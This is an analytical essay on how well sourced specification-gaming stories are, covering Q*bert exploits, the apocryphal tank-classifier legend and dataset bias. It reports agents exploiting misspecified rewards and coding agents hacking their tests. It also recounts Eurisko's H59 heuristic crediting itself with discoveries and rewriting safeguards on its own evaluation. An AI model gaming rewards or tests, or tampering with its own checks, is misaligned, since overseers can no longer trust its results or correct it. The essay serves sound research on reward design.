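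Lehman and colleagues write that a known bug stops the game from counting the jump as a lost life. According to the master list, the agent earns enough points to gain an extra life. The original preprint, *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018), supports the master list, explaining that the agent loses a life and wins it back with the points for the kill. But Patryk Chrabaszcz and Frank Hutter also co-wrote the Lehman collection, and the later published version of their own paper also gives the known bug as the explanation. The researchers seem to have corrected their first explanation, but the master list kept it.

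The difference affects how to classify the case. An agent that earns back its life by scoring points is playing by the rules, as the boat did. If the game fails to register the agent's death, the agent is exploiting a bug.

Lehman and colleagues retell a second Q\*bert exploit but leave out how unreliable it was. After completing the first level in a particular way, the agent hopped around while the platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million, which they compare with a previous record of about 24,000. In their original report, Chrabaszcz and colleagues also note that the same trained network got a low score in 22 of 30 evaluation runs, which differed only in how the game began. The network averaged about 263,000, and the other two training runs with the same method averaged about 16,700 and 5,100.

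### Advice from the collectors, and their caveats

Lehman and colleagues advise practitioners to distrust their own fitness functions and expect to revise them several times. They recommend an adversarial mindset, which means looking for ways an agent could exploit a harmless-looking design choice before the search finds them. They also recommend watching the evolved solutions regularly. Krcah's creatures illustrate why, since someone looking only at the numbers would have seen a tenfold improvement in jumping.

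For AI safety, Lehman et al. offer the collection as concrete evidence that it is hard to predict what an incentive will produce. They add that experienced researchers develop better intuitions but still get comical results in new simulations. Digital evolution might therefore let researchers practise with few resources before they design rewards for more capable systems. Lehman et al. don't test whether these intuitions carry over to other kinds of AI.

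Lehman et al. conclude from the number and variety of their stories that surprise is common in digital evolution. But they describe the collection as "greatest hits", and nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. They acknowledge that every surprise is self-reported, and propose a survey of how often practitioners are surprised. Because the survey would also rely on self-reports, they mention measuring researchers' physiological signals during their work, which they expect would be expensive.

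## The neural-net tank story and Gwern Branwen's list of better examples

Unlike most of the stories that Lehman and colleagues collected, the best-known cautionary tale about neural networks has no firsthand source. In the usual version, the US Army wants a network that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, then train the network on half of each set. It classifies the other half perfectly, but when the Pentagon tries it on new photographs, it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

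The researchers' own test missed the problem because the photographs they held back came from the same days as the ones they trained on. A network that had overfitted, or merely memorised its training photographs, would have failed that test. Dataset bias is harder to catch because it affects the test data too.

Gwern Branwen and several other people looked for the original source of the tank story for more than five years. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen concludes that there probably isn't one.

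### Many versions and no original

Versions of the tank story differ in almost every detail. The tanks appear under cloudy skies in Defense One's *Neural nets find niche* (2008), but in sunshine in a 1992 essay by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart. Another writer blames the angle of the shadows, because the army used the range only in the morning. In another version, the network has to tell real tanks from plywood ones. A 2002 lecture at Rice University moved the story to the Gulf War, with robot tanks that fired wildly on overcast days. One man remembers hearing a version about pigeons in 1984.

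These contradictions are weaker evidence than they look, because people also changed the details of the boat race and the Q\*bert trick, which really happened. The lack of an original source is stronger evidence. According to Branwen, writers who cite anything cite a fairly recent retelling, such as Dreyfus's, and the citations go back no further.

The Dreyfus brothers gave no source and called the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus retold it in a book the same year, in nearly the same words but without calling it a legend, as Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015). Kaufman also pointed out that the story appeals to people because it lets them feel superior to the experts of the day. The AI Incident Database nevertheless lists the tank classifier as an incident, and one of the reports attached to the entry is a copy of *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*.

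### Where the story may have started

Some of the history is documented. In 1964, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall published a paper on recognising tanks in aerial photographs, based on work for a US Army agency. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and that his promised funding then went to another group. Neither the paper nor his recollection mentions a failure.

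The other piece of evidence is a 2013 email from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who had often retold the story. Fredkin said that the story came from him. About half a century earlier, he wrote, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network trained to detect tanks. He stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so the network might have learned only to tell bright from dim. Fredkin didn't mention anyone having checked this.

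Branwen infers the rest. He suggests that Fredkin was listening to Kanal and Randall, that people in the audience repeated his objection until it was treated as fact, and that nobody contradicted them because the reports were classified. Later tellers would have had to explain how the researchers discovered their mistake, so they added the failed Pentagon test. Dreyfus then published a finished version.

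This is plausible, but Fredkin's description doesn't fit Kanal and Randall's work very well. He remembered one picture of a field with tanks and one without, while they used a larger set of images. He also remembered a trained "random net", while Kanal wrote that his group set the weights by statistical methods instead of iterative training. Fredkin may have heard a different talk, or misremembered this one after fifty years.

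Branwen also argues that Kanal and Randall's system probably couldn't have made this mistake. They processed each image with a Laplacian, which compares a pixel with its neighbours. In a simple version, a pixel with brightness *p* and neighbours *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* becomes

*a* + *b* + *c* + *d* − 4*p*.

If the whole photograph gets brighter by *k*, the neighbours add 4*k* and the pixel subtracts 4*k*, so the result stays the same. Shadows, which the network detects in the Dreyfus version, would survive this step because they have edges. Branwen thinks the photographs had similar lighting, which would rule out shadows as a clue too. But he finds the paper's account of its processing "somewhat opaque", so he is too confident when he says in his introduction that the original researchers could not have had this problem.

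He adds that if another Army project were the source, declassified reports about it should have appeared by now. At least one released report describes similar work. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, which is on the CIA's website, lists "Tanks-Versus-Background" experiments and an "Adaptive Learning Program". It may come from Kanal and Randall's project, since Kanal's group was also studying how to correct images for brightness and altitude before classifying them. If it doesn't, their project isn't the only possible source of the story.

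### Minsky's version and a box of insects

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told a milder version in a 2011 video. A perceptron, an early kind of neural network, separated photographs with camouflaged tanks from those without. A few hours later, the researchers realised that they had two rolls of film, developed differently, and that the perceptron was measuring the total amount of light.

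Branwen objects that Minsky names no people, institution or date. But in the same video, Minsky describes a similar case that he saw for himself. A friend in Italy had a perceptron that distinguished Bach's chorales from those by music students. Minsky noticed that the two sets of scores usually had different notes in one corner of the page, and his friend confirmed that the machine was relying on them.

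The lack of records is also weaker evidence against Minsky's version of the tank story than against the usual one. The failed Pentagon project in the usual version should have left some paperwork, whereas the researchers in Minsky's version found the mistake within hours and would probably have fixed it without publishing anything, as researchers in evolutionary computing often did.

The same kind of mistake has certainly happened since. Thomas Dietterich's group photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol. Student workers photographed one box, and therefore one class, at a time, and different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days. The classifier seemed surprisingly good until a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that influence the result, showed that it was relying on the bubbles rather than the insects. Dietterich was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake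 in the book", even if the original story was apocryphal. He now advises people to always randomise, even if they don't know what they are controlling for.

Branwen accepts that dataset bias is real and includes this case on his own page, but he argues that a modern image classifier is unlikely to fail in quite this way. For example, engineers routinely vary the brightness of training images at random, and they usually start from a network that has learned shapes from a million varied photographs. Random brightness changes would not have removed Dietterich's bubbles, though, because the bubbles are shapes.

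### Bad data and wrong rewards

Branwen objects to the tank story mainly because it makes people worry about the wrong thing. He considers dataset bias a fairly self-limiting problem. If a deployed tank detector keeps reporting tanks in empty fields, the photographs it gets wrong can be used to correct it. More data doesn't fix a wrong reward, and he writes that "the better the algorithm is, the more useless (or dangerous) it becomes".

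Later experiments support the point about better algorithms. Researchers built four reinforcement learning environments with deliberately misspecified rewards, and varied the size of the agents' networks, their training time and other aspects of their ability. More capable agents often earned more of the stated reward but less of the true reward, which measured what the researchers wanted. Sometimes the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of ability, and the true reward dropped sharply. Reward hacking is still a problem. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) wrote that systematic ways to detect and reduce it "remain limited", and the coding agents in Rogero's 2026 survey were still hacking their tests.

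The case that dataset bias is minor is less convincing. Branwen cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, in which a classifier's accuracy at recognising cars fell from 57 to 36 percent when they moved it from one collection of photographs to another. He is reassured that the accuracy didn't fall to nearly zero, but the classifier still lost more than a third of its accuracy on nominally the same task. Later work that he also cites found that an older kind of classifier recognised horses by the copyright watermarks on the photographs. A neural network relied on the horses themselves, but may have recognised aeroplanes by the sky behind them.

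Bias also gets corrected only if someone notices the errors. In a 2019 study of a commercial skin cancer classifier, purple marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious moles raised the estimated probability of cancer. Branwen replies that the marks reflect a doctor's concern, so using them might improve the diagnosis. That may be true, but the classifier would then be partly copying the doctor's opinion, which makes it less useful as a second opinion than it appears, and the doctor who drew the mark is unlikely to notice.

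The two problems also overlap when a system learns its reward from data. In a 2019 experiment on the master list, a robot had to push a green object onto a red marker, and its reward came from a classifier trained on images of the finished task. The robot learned to move its arm in a peculiar way that made the classifier output a success probability of 1.0 while the object was still in the wrong place. The classifier's training data included no failures of that kind, and this gap made the reward wrong.

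More data helps in such cases, contrary to what Branwen says about reward problems in general, but the agent may still find exploits that the data doesn't cover. In the video game Road Runner, agents learn to die on purpose because it lets them repeat a part of the first level that is worth more points than the second level. Saunders and colleagues trained a network to block fatal moves. Deaths fell from about one in 200 frames to one in 10,000, but the agent could still find ways of dying that didn't resemble the network's training examples.

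### The lists that Branwen and others made

Branwen's section "Alternative Examples" lists cases that could replace the tank story. He describes them as a few he has found or remembers, and asks for more. The section begins with attempts from the 1940s onwards to calculate the cheapest nutritious diet, which produced meals that people would not necessarily want to eat. It also includes dolphins that were rewarded for clearing rubbish from their tank and learned to make more rubbish.

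Many of the newer entries describe penalties and measures that backfired. Peter Whidden penalised an agent for losing Pokémon battles, and it avoided pressing the button to continue after a loss. CycleGAN, an image-conversion system, had to turn a picture into a different kind of picture and then reconstruct the original. It learned to hide information about the original in the converted picture, which made the reconstruction easier.

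In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues were training a text generator on human ratings when a change to their code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. The same bug reversed a penalty meant to keep the text natural. Reversing only the reward would probably have produced nonsense, but with both reversed, the model learned to write fluent obscenities while the developers slept.

Stuart Armstrong's *Examples of AI's behaving badly* dates from 2015, but he must have kept adding to it, because it includes an incident from 2016. Computer-controlled ships in the game Elite Dangerous suddenly had devastating weapons, and news sites reported that the AI had invented them. A commenter on Armstrong's post cited one of the game's programmers, who said that a networking bug had mixed up the weapons' statistics. There was no sign that the ships had learned anything. The 2024 copy of the master list,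 *Specification Gaming Examples*, still includes the case and credits Armstrong.

The comments on his post contain better examples. One reader described a program that scheduled school classes to minimise walking between two buildings a kilometre apart. Someone had forgotten to enter the distances to the cafeteria, so the program treated them as zero. It produced a timetable with a calculated walking distance of zero, in which every student moved between the buildings through the cafeteria.

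Catherine Olsson's collection is harder to assess because she kept it private. She summed up the problem for Simonite as "Today's algorithms do what you say, not what you meant". In one of her two entries on the master list, a four-legged robot that was supposed to carry a ball on its back dropped it into a leg joint and wriggled across the floor, so that the ball never fell.

Alex Irpan's essay of February 2018 adds three anecdotes from other researchers, which Branwen quotes in full. In one, an agent learning to cross a room kept losing points and rarely found any. Leaving the room ended the attempt without a penalty, so the agent walked straight out. In another, a robot arm had to reach a point above a table, but the programmer had defined the point relative to the table and hadn't fixed the table in place. The arm hit the table so hard that the table fell over, and the target landed next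 to the arm. In the third, a robot was supposed to hammer in a nail but punched it instead. After its designers added a reward for picking up the hammer, the robot picked it up and threw it at the nail.

Irpan calls these "secondhand accounts" and says he hasn't seen videos of them. He finds them plausible because of his own experience with reinforcement learning.

### Eurisko's credit-claiming rule

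The other entry Olsson supplied, which Armstrong also had, concerns Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's discovery program. Eurisko looked for both concepts and heuristics, which are rules of thumb that suggest what to try next. It stored each one as a set of labelled slots, including one for its worth and one for its creator. Because heuristics were stored in the same form as everything else, the program could improve them in the same way, and a heuristic could change the records used to judge it.

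In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat describes H59, one of the first heuristics the program produced. It soon had a worth of 999, nearly the highest possible. Lenat was excited but couldn't tell what made it good, so he monitored it and found that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could change any safeguard that Lenat wrote. He finally put a small amount of code where the rest of the program couldn't modify it. Eurisko also produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. This bug needed no repair, because the heuristic was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

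Most lists rely on a journalist's version of the story rather than Lenat's own short, clear account. Johnson (1984) told much the same story in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, but also mentioned a separate bug in which a heuristic triggers itself in an endless loop. Armstrong copied both passages under one heading, so they read like a single story. The master list cites Johnson and calls Eurisko a "game-playing agent" that "accrues points". Eurisko did design fleets for the war game Traveller, but Lenat reports H59 as part of its work on heuristics.

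The master list also has an entry for the Traveller fleets, which won a national tournament in 1981 and again the next year. According to the entry, Eurisko built a very large number of "stationary and defenseless ships". Johnson describes a 1981 fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow because of their heavy armour, with many small guns. The tournament's organisers disliked the result and threatened to end the competition if Lenat won a third time. But the goal was to win under the rules, and the fleet did that, so this looks more like an unusual solution than specification gaming.

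Researchers may now be able to study Eurisko directly. Lenat's old files at Stanford were password-protected until he died. White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes finding the program among them, and seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions for running it. Someone could check how the program awarded worth and credit, although a new run might never produce another H59.

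### How well sourced are the examples?

The lists mix research papers with social media posts, and the one-line summaries don't show which is which. The table grades seven cases by how close the original account is to the event and how much of that account an outsider could check. In the timing case, an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to classify images instead inferred their labels from where they were stored on the hard drive.

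| Case | Original account | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Eurisko's H59 | Journal article by the program's author | Strong, and the code survives |
| Reversed reward | Research paper by the team that made the mistake | Strong |
| Vibrating soccer robot | Research paper, repeating what the designers told one of its authors | Fair |
| Backwards Roomba | Tweet by the person who trained it | Weak, but first-hand |
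| Hard-drive timing | Comment on a Hacker News thread about Microsoft's employee rankings | Weak |
| Irpan's three anecdotes | Stories from unnamed researchers | Very weak |
| Elite Dangerous weapons | News reports about a networking bug | Not an example of gaming |

Most examples on Branwen's list are better sourced than the tank story. A reader can usually find a named person who saw the behaviour, and often a paper or a recording. But Irpan's anecdotes, like Minsky's tank story, have no names, dates or places. The main difference is that Irpan says so. The Dreyfus brothers also included a warning when they told the tank story, but it disappeared within a year.

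The list's best defence is that it doesn't depend on any one entry. If someone disproved the hammer story, the papers would still show that agents exploit badly designed rewards. Some of the weak stories also have better-documented counterparts. Irpan's second anecdote, for example, closely resembles a 2018 bug report, cited in the master list, about a robot arm that was supposed to slide a block to a target but moved the table instead.

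Someone could defend the tank story in the same way, by pointing to Dietterich's insects. Branwen answers that people should then tell the insect story instead. By the same reasoning, he should replace Irpan's falling table with the bug report.
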